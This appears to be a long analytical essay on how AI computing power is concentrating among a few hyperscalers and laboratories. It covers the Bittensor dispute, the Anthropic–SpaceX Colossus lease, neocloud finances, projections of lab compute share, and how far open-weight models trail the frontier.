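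Steeves denied most of this the next day. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports that he said he had no power to suspend payments. He said he had sold some of his tokens in Covenant AI's subnets because the subnets weren't running, and that this affected their payments just as any other holder's sale would. He said the sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He acknowledged that he had temporarily stopped Dare from deleting posts that Steeves described as honest criticism. He did not respond to the claim that he controlled upgrades.

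The public statements don't settle who was right. But Bittensor's design gave three people the power to approve upgrades, however many people owned the chips. Even on Steeves's account, token holders could, by buying or selling, change what a subnet's contributors earned, and large holders could change it more than small ones. Similarly, many people own Bitcoin mining machines, but a few pool operators coordinate most of the work.

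The contributors did have some protection, because they kept their chips and Covenant AI had released the model's parameters under a licence that lets anyone use them. BlockEden.xyz reports that other participants restarted all three of the company's subnets from open code. The freedom to leave is more useful when the software and the model are public, because contributors can take both with them.

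The people who had organised the run were harder to replace. TAO Daily's *Teutonic is live* describes how Steeves rebuilt the training subnet under the name Teutonic and promised a model with a trillion parameters. Participants now compete to submit the model with the lowest loss, instead of training one model together. The current winner receives all the subnet's payments until somebody beats it, which probably favours whoever has the most computing power. BlockEden.xyz expected the trillion-parameter run in May 2026. The subnet has since produced Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, with 10 billion parameters. greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*, a copy of the description of a planned 110-billion-parameter successor, lists the successor's parameters as random and not yet trained.

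Control was also concentrated within the runs. Covenant AI chose the model, the data and the learning rate, and peers could decide only whether to take part. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the Pluralis-8B run "was not decentralized". Pluralis ran a single service that controlled who could join, assigned each machine its piece of the model and could expel a machine by not renewing its credentials. The company's own machines held the first and last pieces and did all the averaging.

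Pluralis hopes that contributors will eventually own such models collectively, because no single party would hold all the parameters. It develops the idea in *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026). In Pluralis-8B, however, the company had machines working on all seven pieces, so it could have assembled the whole model on its own.

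## How dispersed chips come to serve a few laboratories

The people who contributed chips to Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B kept their hardware, but in each project one company decided what the hardware computed. Reconcentration is the return of ownership or control to a few operators after a period of dispersal, and it can happen in several ways.

### Routes back to a few operators

One way to measure reconcentration is to track the share of the world's AI computing power that the largest owners hold and the share that the largest users direct, counting, for example, the top five of each. One share can change without the other. Suppose a thousand owners hold equal numbers of chips and 800 of them lease their chips to the same laboratory. Any five owners still hold only 0.5% of the chips, but the laboratory directs 80%.

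| Route | Who owns the chips afterwards | Who decides what they do | What the original owner keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale | The buyer | The buyer | The money |
| Merger | The merged company | Its management | Shares, with whatever votes they carry |
| Long exclusive lease | The original owner | The tenant, until the lease ends | The rent, and old chips at the end |
| Pooling under one coordinator | The original owner | The coordinator | The chips, any rewards and usually the freedom to leave |

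A seller who regrets the sale must buy new chips at the current price and wait for delivery. A long lease can come close to a sale because chips improve so quickly. After five years, a new chip does about 4.5 times as much for the same money, so the old one is worth at most 22% of its original price when the owner regains control of it. An owner who leases for three months at a time gives up far less. Pooling usually leaves owners the most formal freedom, though the Bittensor dispute showed how much power a coordinator can gain over members who remain free to leave.

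Small owners can also lose share without signing a contract, if others buy chips faster. Epoch AI finds that the private sector's share of the computing power in AI supercomputers rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Public clusters grew about 34-fold in those six years, but private ones grew faster. This is dilution rather than reconcentration, since governments and universities kept control of their machines, but it reduces an owner's share of the total just as effectively.

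### Who owned and who used the chips at the end of 2025

Epoch AI estimates who owns AI chips by dividing chip sales among buyers, using company accounts and analysts' estimates. It first reported that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle held about two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), published in April, put their share at over 70%, with about 25% for Google alone and just over 5% for all Chinese companies. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad. In an updated estimate, the five companies' share rose from 63% in the first quarter of 2024 to 71% in the last quarter of 2025.

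Much of that gain was also dilution. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025 alone, so the combined holdings of everyone outside the five more than doubled over the whole period, even as their share fell from 37% to 29%. Chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and 29% of that is 5.8 million. Chinese companies held about a million of these and xAI about 600,000, which leaves some 4 million for neoclouds, governments, universities, smaller developers and private individuals. Epoch AI has no full breakdown of those 4 million, so we can't tell from its data how many belong to small owners.

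The figures for use are quite different from the figures for ownership, because OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Google and Meta own a great deal, but their laboratories have to share it with advertising, recommendation systems and, in Google's case, cloud customers. The estimates below come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Chips take time to install, so the table gives each laboratory's share of two possible totals for computing power in operation, 16 million H100-equivalents if installation takes one quarter and 12 million if it takes two.

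| Laboratory | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | Share of 16 million | Share of 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 11% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 10% | 13% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 7% | 10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 6% | 8% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 4% | 5% |
| All five | 6,127,000 | 38% | 51% |

In May 2026, Epoch AI judged that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the operational total and that the five laboratories together probably used less than half. The later estimates agree with the OpenAI figure whether installation takes one quarter or two. They put the five laboratories' combined share at less than half if installation takes one quarter, and at about half if it takes two. The figures for individual laboratories are also rough, and DeepMind's could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

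Ownership was therefore more concentrated than use by the leading laboratories, but use was becoming more concentrated. OpenAI's computing power grew about 4.5-fold in 2025 while the world's tripled, which implies that OpenAI's share had been only about 7% a year earlier.

### The rental of Colossus 1

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, xAI's first large cluster in Memphis, from SpaceX, which had acquired xAI. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) gives the cluster's size as more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia chips. Anthropic was short of chips because it had planned for tenfold growth in a year, but its revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of 80-fold in the first quarter. xAI kept its newer cluster, Colossus 2, for its own work. According to Tom's Hardware, Colossus 1's mix of chip generations made it inefficient for tightly synchronised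 training but still suitable for inference, which Anthropic needed.

The contract soon grew. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the terms SpaceX disclosed in June with those Anthropic disclosed in October.

| Term | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rent at full delivery | $1.25 billion a month | About $3.1 billion a month |
| Total if the agreements run their course | $44–46 billion, to May 2029 | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 |
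| Earliest notice | After three months | January and March 2027 |
| Length of notice, for either party | 90 days | 90 days |

The June terms covered about 325,000 chips across both Colossus sites, at an average rent of $3,850 per chip a month, or $5.27 an hour. The original Colossus hardware cost about $35,000 per chip, so the average rent would cover that in about nine months, before electricity and staff. The older chips would probably take longer to pay off, because the newer ones at Colossus 2 are faster and presumably account for more of the rent. Few owners would train a modest model of their own instead of accepting such an offer.

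Once the initial periods end, SpaceX can still end a good deal by giving notice and taking the chips back, or threaten to do so and ask for more money. According to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said the company had asked for the short term because "we might need it back at some point". In Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*, he said the lease might continue at a lower, equal or higher price, or end. He also claimed a right to reclaim the computing power if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity, but Fortune (2026) noted that the formal announcement contained no such clause. If the contract does contain one, SpaceX's judgement of what counts as harm would have considerable influence over Anthropic's access to the chips.

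SpaceX would also give up revenue by leaving. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*, relays a Bloomberg report that Anthropic was the unnamed customer behind 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, or about $5.0 billion. At the full rent of $3.1 billion a month, and with SpaceX's other revenue unchanged, that share would rise to about half. SpaceX told regulators in June that it could easily find other customers for the chips because computing power was so scarce. If that is right, SpaceX can credibly threaten to leave while the shortage lasts. In a glut, SpaceX would have to take the same threat from Anthropic seriously.

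Anthropic seems to be preparing to stop renting from SpaceX. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) analyses the company's amended prospectus, which reports $5.0 billion of short-term computing power in the third quarter, at a much higher price than comparable capacity on multi-year contracts. Neither company says that this was the SpaceX rental, but the sums match. Anthropic plans to replace short-term capacity with cheaper long-term leases, but it may have to wait for them. SpaceX can give notice from January 2027, while Anthropic expects to pay for nearly all of its conditional or terminable commitments after September 2027, which suggests that much of that capacity will come late.

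Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1 from SpaceXAI didn't change the combined share of the five best-supplied laboratories, because both companies are among them, but it did concentrate use within the five. Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, equal to half of what SpaceXAI used at the end of 2025 and a quarter of what Anthropic used then.

### Landlords who are also rivals

Most of the other companies that rent computing power to Anthropic have committed for longer. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report on an earlier draft of the prospectus, says that most of the planned spending is under contracts that cannot be canceled. The amended prospectus lists $895 billion in commitments of every kind, of which about $214 billion is conditional or can be terminated. The remaining three-quarters binds both sides, in some cases for many years.

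Google, Amazon and Microsoft supply Anthropic with computing power, invest in it, buy its models and compete with it. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning in its prospectus that these companies could put their own needs first, and could learn how its business works from its use of their chips. A firm contract limits what they can do with capacity they have already promised, so their power lies mainly in what they agree to supply next and at what price.

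Anthropic has reduced that power in two ways. It spent years on software that moves its work between Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips, so it can more easily do without any one supplier. It has also begun to lease chips directly, in data centres where partners provide the land and electricity. The rent comes to $125.2 billion over five years. Anthropic will own neither the buildings nor the chips, but it will depend less on companies that sell competing models.

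### Neoclouds

Neoclouds add chip owners outside the hyperscalers, which should favor dispersal, but a neocloud with one very large customer may have little choice about whom it serves. Microsoft supplied 62% of the revenue of CoreWeave, the best-known neocloud, in 2024. *Customer Concentration, Explained* (Sean, 2026) finds that the largest customer's share had fallen to 30% in the quarter to September 2026, and was 33% at CoreWeave's competitor Nebius.

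Thirty per cent of revenue is still a lot for a company with heavy debts to get from one customer. Dina (2026), in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*, puts CoreWeave's revenue for the quarter at $3.66 billion, so its largest customer paid about $1.1 billion. CoreWeave's interest bill was $846 million, so losing that customer without a replacement would cost it more in revenue than it pays in interest.

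Customers now also help to finance the company. *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that customers advanced $2.1 billion in the quarter and that CoreWeave expects $9 billion of prepayments. CoreWeave also has $132.5 billion of signed business still to deliver, or about nine years' worth at the current rate. It can refuse new customers or decline to renew old ones, but it can't easily take back chips that a customer has paid for in advance. A university that wanted those chips for three months would have to wait behind customers who signed years ago.

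Smaller neoclouds need a laboratory's commitment to borrow against, so they depend on the laboratory before they own any chips. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists up to $86 billion of planned Anthropic spending with two of them, Nscale and Lambda. Nscale must use its best efforts to find financing, and $34.9 billion of the Lambda commitment ends if Lambda can't secure the lease on its building. If lenders refuse, the neocloud loses its customer and Anthropic loses the capacity.

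Musk predicted in October that lenders' caution would bring "guppy-level death and consolidation" to more than 200 neoclouds. He runs a competitor with income from rockets and satellites, so he has an interest in saying so. If he is right, companies with cash will probably acquire the failed neoclouds' chips through sales and mergers. But a wave of bankruptcies could also put many cheap used chips on the market, giving small owners their best chance in years to buy some.

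### Former Bitcoin miners

A Bitcoin miner who moves into AI has to replace the mining machines. The valuable part of the old business is the site and its grid connection. The miner often becomes a landlord, and someone else supplies the chips.

Applied Digital started out hosting Bitcoin machines at sites including Ellendale, North Dakota. Epoch AI's list of AI supercomputers includes Applied Digital's plans to lease CoreWeave a 100-megawatt building there, followed by a 150-megawatt one. CoreWeave also has an option on a third building, of 150 megawatts, which Applied Digital can't offer to anyone else while the option lasts. Together, the three buildings could hold perhaps 180,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. Once the leases begin, Applied Digital can bargain over their renewal, but it has no say in what the chips compute. CoreWeave has little say either, because it rents the chips to its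 own customers.

The owners of such a site can refuse to sell it. In July 2025 CoreWeave agreed to buy Core Scientific, a Bitcoin miner that was already leasing sites to it, for about $9 billion in CoreWeave shares. Core Scientific's shareholders voted the deal down that October. The company stayed independent, but CoreWeave went on renting from it, so the vote did not change how the chips were used.

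These conversions are closer to reconcentration in the strict sense than the hyperscalers' growth is, because the sites once served an industry in which many people owned machines.

### From 20% to 80% in five years

Epoch AI offers a simple illustration of how far this could go. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's AI computing power, and theirs quadruples each year while the world total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year:

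share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t.

| Years | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 20% | 27% | 36% | 47% | 63% | 84% |

The share doubles after 2.4 years (ln 2 ÷ ln(4/3)) and doubles again, to 80%, 4.8 years from the start. Epoch AI rounds these figures to 2.5 and five years and calls the calculation naïve. It cannot serve as a long-run forecast, because the share would pass 100% in the sixth year.

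The projection becomes doubtful well before then. The two laboratories are part of the world total, so if their computing power quadruples each year while the total only triples, everyone else's must grow more slowly. It grows 2.75-fold in the first year but only 1.28-fold in the fifth, a sharp slowdown for a group that includes cloud companies' other customers, Meta's advertising business and the whole of China. That could happen if the laboratories outbid them all, but that is a strong assumption, and it is easy to miss when the growth rate is simply held constant.

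Suppose instead that everyone else's computing power keeps growing 2.75-fold a year. The ratio of the laboratories' computing power to everyone else's then rises 1.45-fold (4/2.75) each year. The laboratories' share still doubles in 2.6 years, but it is only 62% after five years and takes 7.4 years to reach 80%.

The gap between the two growth rates matters even more. OpenAI expects its data centres to reach a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, up from 1.9 in 2025, its power use would grow 2.5-fold a year instead of threefold. Better chips have raised its computing power per watt by about a third each year, so its computing power would grow about 3.35-fold a year. The table applies this rate to both laboratories.

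| Yearly growth | Starting share | Years to 40% | Years to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories 4×, world 3× | 20% | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Laboratories 4×, world 3× | 15% | 3.4 | 5.8 |
| Laboratories 4×, everyone else 2.75× | 20% | 2.6 | 7.4 |
| Laboratories 3.35×, world 3× | 20% | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| Laboratories 3.35×, world 2.5× | 20% | 2.4 | 4.7 |

If growth slows modestly at the laboratories but not in the rest of the industry, the timeline lengthens from five years to more than twelve. Epoch AI thinks 70% annual growth in spending is consistent with anything from twofold to threefold growth in the world's computing power, so the data don't rule out any row of the table. The faster rows look more likely in the near term, because outside forecasts for the end of 2026 imply roughly another year of fourfold growth at both laboratories.

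Money could slow the laboratories down after that. Investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Once the laboratories use most of the world's chips, they can keep quadrupling their computing power only if the world's total nearly quadruples too, and Epoch AI calculates that this would require investment to more than double every year. Rapid growth already seems expensive. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's spending on computing power rose by 77% and its revenue by 47%, so its computing costs rose from 48 to 58 cents per dollar of revenue. This is only one quarter, and costly short-term rentals explain much of the increase, but a laboratory has to rely on such rentals when it grows faster than its long-term suppliers can build.

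### The remainder, and the power to refuse

The chips that the leading laboratories don't use are in use for other work. Epoch AI suggests that part of this work comes from smaller developers and people running open-weight models, and part from image and video generation, biology, robotics and recommendation systems. This is a problem for the argument that chips end up with whoever trains the strongest models. Outside estimates from mid-2025 suggested that Meta used about half of its AI chips to choose advertisements and posts, at a time when laboratories badly wanted more chips. Laboratories are often the highest bidders, but Meta presumably earned more by using those chips itself than any laboratory would have paid for them.

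Ownership of new chips has also become slightly less concentrated. Nvidia said that customers other than the five hyperscalers led its growth in the quarter to January 2026, and that the five accounted for slightly over half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI had estimated their share at more than 55% over the preceding year. But some of the other buyers are neoclouds, which may well rent the new chips to OpenAI or Anthropic.

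A landlord's power to end or reprice a lease is probably the stronger counterweight. Colossus 1 provides about a fifth of the combined total of that cluster and the computing power Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Anthropic would lose that share if SpaceX took the cluster back, so it has to take such a landlord's wishes seriously. An owner with a single eight-chip server has the same legal right to refuse, but Anthropic would not notice the loss. About 37,500 of these owners would have to refuse at once to withdraw as much computing power as SpaceX can alone.

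## What it would mean for smaller holdings to stay relevant

The owner of one server can't put much pressure on a laboratory by refusing to rent to it. Smaller holdings of computing power could stay relevant in other ways. People who hope they will may be judging relevance by any of four standards, and a holding can meet one while failing another.

### Four standards for one cluster

Suppose a university owns 1,000 H100s in one cluster. At 3.5 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second each, they perform about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days.

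| Standard | What the holder must do | The university's result |
|---|---|---|
| Match the frontier | Train a model as capable as the best in existence | Fails, with 0.6% of the compute of the Grok 4 run |
| Follow at a fixed delay | Reach each new level a set time after the leaders | Can follow about two years behind, but only if the cluster keeps growing |
| Pass a fixed level | Train a model good enough for a particular purpose | Passes for many purposes, and for more each year |
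| Supply the frontier | Provide something the leading laboratories would miss | Can sell chip-hours, but a laboratory could easily replace them |

The standard that matters depends on what people want the chips for. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on the phone, without a signal. That model only has to reach a fixed level of performance, and it stays just as useful to the farmers however far the frontier advances. A hospital defending its network against attackers who use newer models can tolerate only a short delay behind the frontier. People who want widely held computing power to keep the strongest AI in check can tolerate very little delay or none.

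Colossus 1 meets the supply standard even though it trains nothing for its owner, because Anthropic would struggle to replace it quickly. Small owners can also supply frontier laboratories. Epoch AI describes SYNTHETIC-2, a project in which Prime Intellect used scattered machines to generate synthetic training data. But a laboratory can get such data from many sources, so no single contributor gains much influence by supplying it.

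A fixed delay is harder to maintain than it sounds, because the follower's computing power has to grow as fast as the leader's. Say that frontier runs keep growing fivefold a year and that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds each year. The leader's run of d years ago was 5^d times smaller than today's, and newer methods let a follower repeat it with 3^d times less compute. The share of the leader's current compute that the follower needs is therefore

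15^(−d).

To stay four months behind the leader, a university would need 41% of the leader's computing power. It would need 7% to stay a year behind and 0.4% to stay two years behind. If it never bought another chip, it would fall another seven months behind every year, because better methods would triple what its chips could achieve while the leader's effective compute grew fifteenfold. Even this assumes that the university learns each new method as soon as the leader does.

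### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models provide the best evidence on delay, since anyone with enough hardware can run them. Epoch AI found that from January 2026 the best open models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

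Raschka (2026) gives a newer figure in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, published on 3 December. For each open-weight model, he measures the time from the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score to the day the open-weight model's weights became public.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
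| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was the best open-weight model in early December. By then its delay had grown from 64 days to 93, because nobody had released a better open-weight model in the intervening 29 days. The delay grows by a day each day and drops when a stronger open-weight model appears, so figures taken on release days are lower than the average delay users experience. The figures also depend on the index used. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that on another index the model had already overtaken OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra when Moonshot launched it in October, about a week and a half before the promised release of the weights.

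Harder or more specialised tests give longer delays. An analysis on the forum LessWrong, *how far behind are open models*, used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind on cyber skills. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated 4 to 7 months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

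Mozilla uses data from METR, an independent AI evaluator, to convert the delay into a difference in the length of tasks that models can complete. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person 12 hours. The task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months, so a delay of 4.4 months shortens it by a factor of 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74. The best open-weight model would therefore manage tasks of about 7 hours. Mozilla also finds that the task length for open-weight models doubles faster, every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months.

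There are reasons to doubt that smaller holdings will stay relevant. Lambert (2026) observes in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that every four to six months, a new open-weight model sets off talk that the gap with closed models has never been smaller. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against measuring the gap over several years with one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits the models of a particular era. Nearly all recent models score close to the maximum on an old benchmark, which hides any difference between them.

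### How laboratories with less compute catch up

Most developers of open-weight models have far less compute than the leaders. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the open-weight developers MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) combined. Such a developer has to use its compute more efficiently, but an efficiency gain closes the gap only if the leaders can't make equal use of it.

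Smaller laboratories could also stay relevant by inventing better methods. DeepSeek invented cheaper forms of attention and reinforcement learning, and a small laboratory can take a risk on an unusual design because a failed run costs it less. But testing ideas takes compute too, and some inventions save more at large scale than at small scale. The leaders also pay better, with junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earning around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Epoch AI thinks that laboratories with more compute probably innovate faster, if anything.

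**Borrowing methods.** After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several laboratories built their own within months. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with a speculative estimate of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. But even a laboratory that understood a new method immediately would need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the leaders would use that time to advance. The leaders can also borrow from followers, most easily from those who publish their work. Small developers can therefore contribute ideas to the frontier, but the leaders get those ideas without paying for them.

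**Learning from a stronger model's outputs.** A developer can ask a strong model many questions and train a weaker one on the answers, a method loosely called distillation. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, a version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with R1's 79.8%. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9%. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude in what Anthropic described as a large campaign.

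Epoch AI guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap several times without closing it. That roughly fits the 15^(−d) rule, under which a delay of four months takes 41% of the leader's compute. Laboratories with about 10% have managed such a delay, so they must have saved another factor of four somewhere. (The comparison is loose, because the tenfold gap is in total spending on compute and the rule concerns single runs.)

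Followers can't count on distillation indefinitely, because the leaders could keep their strongest models to themselves or sell access only to chosen customers. Distilled models also tend to do better on the benchmarks their developers targeted than on other tasks, and a developer still needs large-scale reinforcement learning to make a model reason well in many settings.

### Research costs more than the final run

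If followers could copy everything, they would spend most of their compute budget on the final training run and little on experiments. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, checked this against filings MiniMax and Z.ai made before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. They compared the two companies' spending with an earlier estimate of OpenAI's.

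| Developer | Period | Research and training compute | Share on final runs | Spending on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

For each dollar on final runs, OpenAI spent more than nine on other research, Z.ai about seven, and MiniMax about three and a half. MiniMax's figure suggests that it saved money by learning from others, but Z.ai's is not much lower than OpenAI's. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on the estimated cost of one video model, Hailuo 02. Without the Hailuo models, final runs make up about 12% of MiniMax's spending, although that is too low because the total still includes the Hailuo models' research costs. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the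 matter. They also note that experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the actual FLOP than of the spending.

A consortium that raises only enough for a final run may therefore have between a tenth and a quarter of what it needs, unless it can copy a published training recipe. But experiments suit scattered owners better than the final run does. Many experiments are small, separate jobs that fit on one cluster, so a hundred owners could test a hundred ideas without fast links between their clusters. They would still need somebody to choose the ideas and combine the results.

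### What DeepSeek-V3 shows about small budgets

DeepSeek-V3 suggests that smaller clusters can still matter. It uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The university's 1,000 H100s could do that in 109 days. At $2 per GPU-hour, this would cost about $5.2 million.

DeepSeek then built stronger models on V3 with little extra compute. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates, and those for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative.

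| Model | Release | Training FLOP | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

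DeepSeek's updated R1 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet three months later with an eighth of the compute. Its V3.2 came within a point of Grok 4 in under five months with less than 1% of the compute, though that comparison favors DeepSeek, because Epoch AI thinks Grok 4 was inefficient for its size. A small final training run can produce a model that follows the frontier closely.

Dispersed owners still may not have been able to make V3. DeepSeek trained it in one central cluster, with one team making all the decisions, and the $5.2 million excludes earlier experiments. But spreading the same run over the internet might not have wasted much compute. Seventeen eight-chip H100 servers can hold one copy of the model in training, so the run would need about 13 groups of that size, even with a 1.5-fold penalty per eightfold increase in nodes. That is about 1,770 chips instead of 1,090. It would be harder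 to provide each server with a connection of more than 30 Gbps, or to find a compression method that works at that scale. The run would also be about seven times as large as Covenant-72B's.

Leading open-weight models have grown since. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek-V4, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Holding one copy of K3 in training would take about 70 of those servers. Parameter count alone doesn't determine the FLOP of a run, but K3's successor also needed more compute after pretraining. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot gave it substantially more reinforcement learning than K3. A group of owners who could have trained a V3 in 2024 might not be able to train the model that holds the same position in 2026.

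### Capability that owners inherit

Most people who run open-weight models could not have made them. The best models come from central developers with a great deal of money, mainly Chinese companies since 2025 and mostly Meta before that, as Lambert notes. The four-month delay therefore measures how far Moonshot or DeepSeek is behind Anthropic, not how far behind dispersed owners would be if they had to train their own models. If the releases stopped, owners could keep running the last models, but their delay would grow by a day each day, as it did for a month after Kimi K3.1 Pro.

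Developers have changed their minds more than once about whether to release models openly. Mark Zuckerberg published an essay favouring open models in July 2024, but Meta later backed away from them. By April 2026 it was planning to open its next models "eventually". Alibaba has shown signs of moving towards closed releases, while Baidu abandoned its commitment to closed models after seeing DeepSeek's success. Governments could also intervene. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

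The developer also decides which abilities the owners get. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot reduced its ability to write working exploits, programs that take advantage of security flaws. This may well have been wise, but a hospital that wants to test its own defences gets a weaker tool than Moonshot has. Owners also can't easily rebuild a model to suit their own needs. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the usual definition of open source requires.

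The best answer to this objection is that a given capability becomes cheaper to train over time. If the compute needed falls by two-thirds a year, training a model as good as DeepSeek-V3 takes only about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP two years later. About 120 H100s could do that in 100 days, at a cost of roughly $580,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. Owners who lost access to new releases could then train a model that only a well-funded laboratory could have trained in 2024. Some already train their own models. A Swiss public consortium, for example, used public supercomputers to train a national model and released the weights, data and code.

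Reaching a given level of performance takes less compute over time only for developers who know the newer methods. LLaMA-2-70B took about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP in 2023. At the same rate of progress, matching it in early 2026 should have taken about 4.5 × 10²² FLOP, but Covenant-72B used more than ten times that and performed about as well as LLaMA-2-70B. Old multiple-choice tests may miss some of Covenant-72B's strengths, and pooling computing power makes training less efficient. Still, a gap that large suggests that the contributors got little benefit from two and a half years of progress elsewhere. If open developers stopped publishing their methods as well as their weights, small owners would find it harder to pass even a fixed level of performance.

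### A fixed delay when progress speeds up

Staying within four months of the leaders is worth less when they advance faster. Between August and October 2026, METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up its research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's central estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

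From METR's graph, *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) estimates the recent trend on Anthropic's index at about 29 points a year, so the earlier trend was about 15. A four-month delay used to mean a gap of 5 points and now means nearly 10, so a follower would have to halve its delay to keep the gap at 5. The effect on task length could be larger. If the 5.5-month doubling time for closed models also halved, a 4.4-month delay would mean that the leaders' models could handle tasks 3 times as long as the followers' could, instead of 1.74 times. When the leaders' models could handle 12-hour tasks, the followers' would manage 4-hour tasks instead of 7-hour ones.

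Followers may not even be able to keep the delay constant. If the leader gained 29 points a year while a follower still gained 15, a four-month delay would grow to almost ten months within a year. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why the leader might pull away. Progress comes from better methods and more training compute, so if compute isn't growing any faster, doubling the overall rate of progress requires methods to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need compute for experiments, and AI doesn't provide it, so their labour has to become four to nine times as productive. Because each discovery makes the next one harder, Cotra puts the current figure at perhaps ten. A follower with older models and fewer chips to run them on would probably get a smaller boost.

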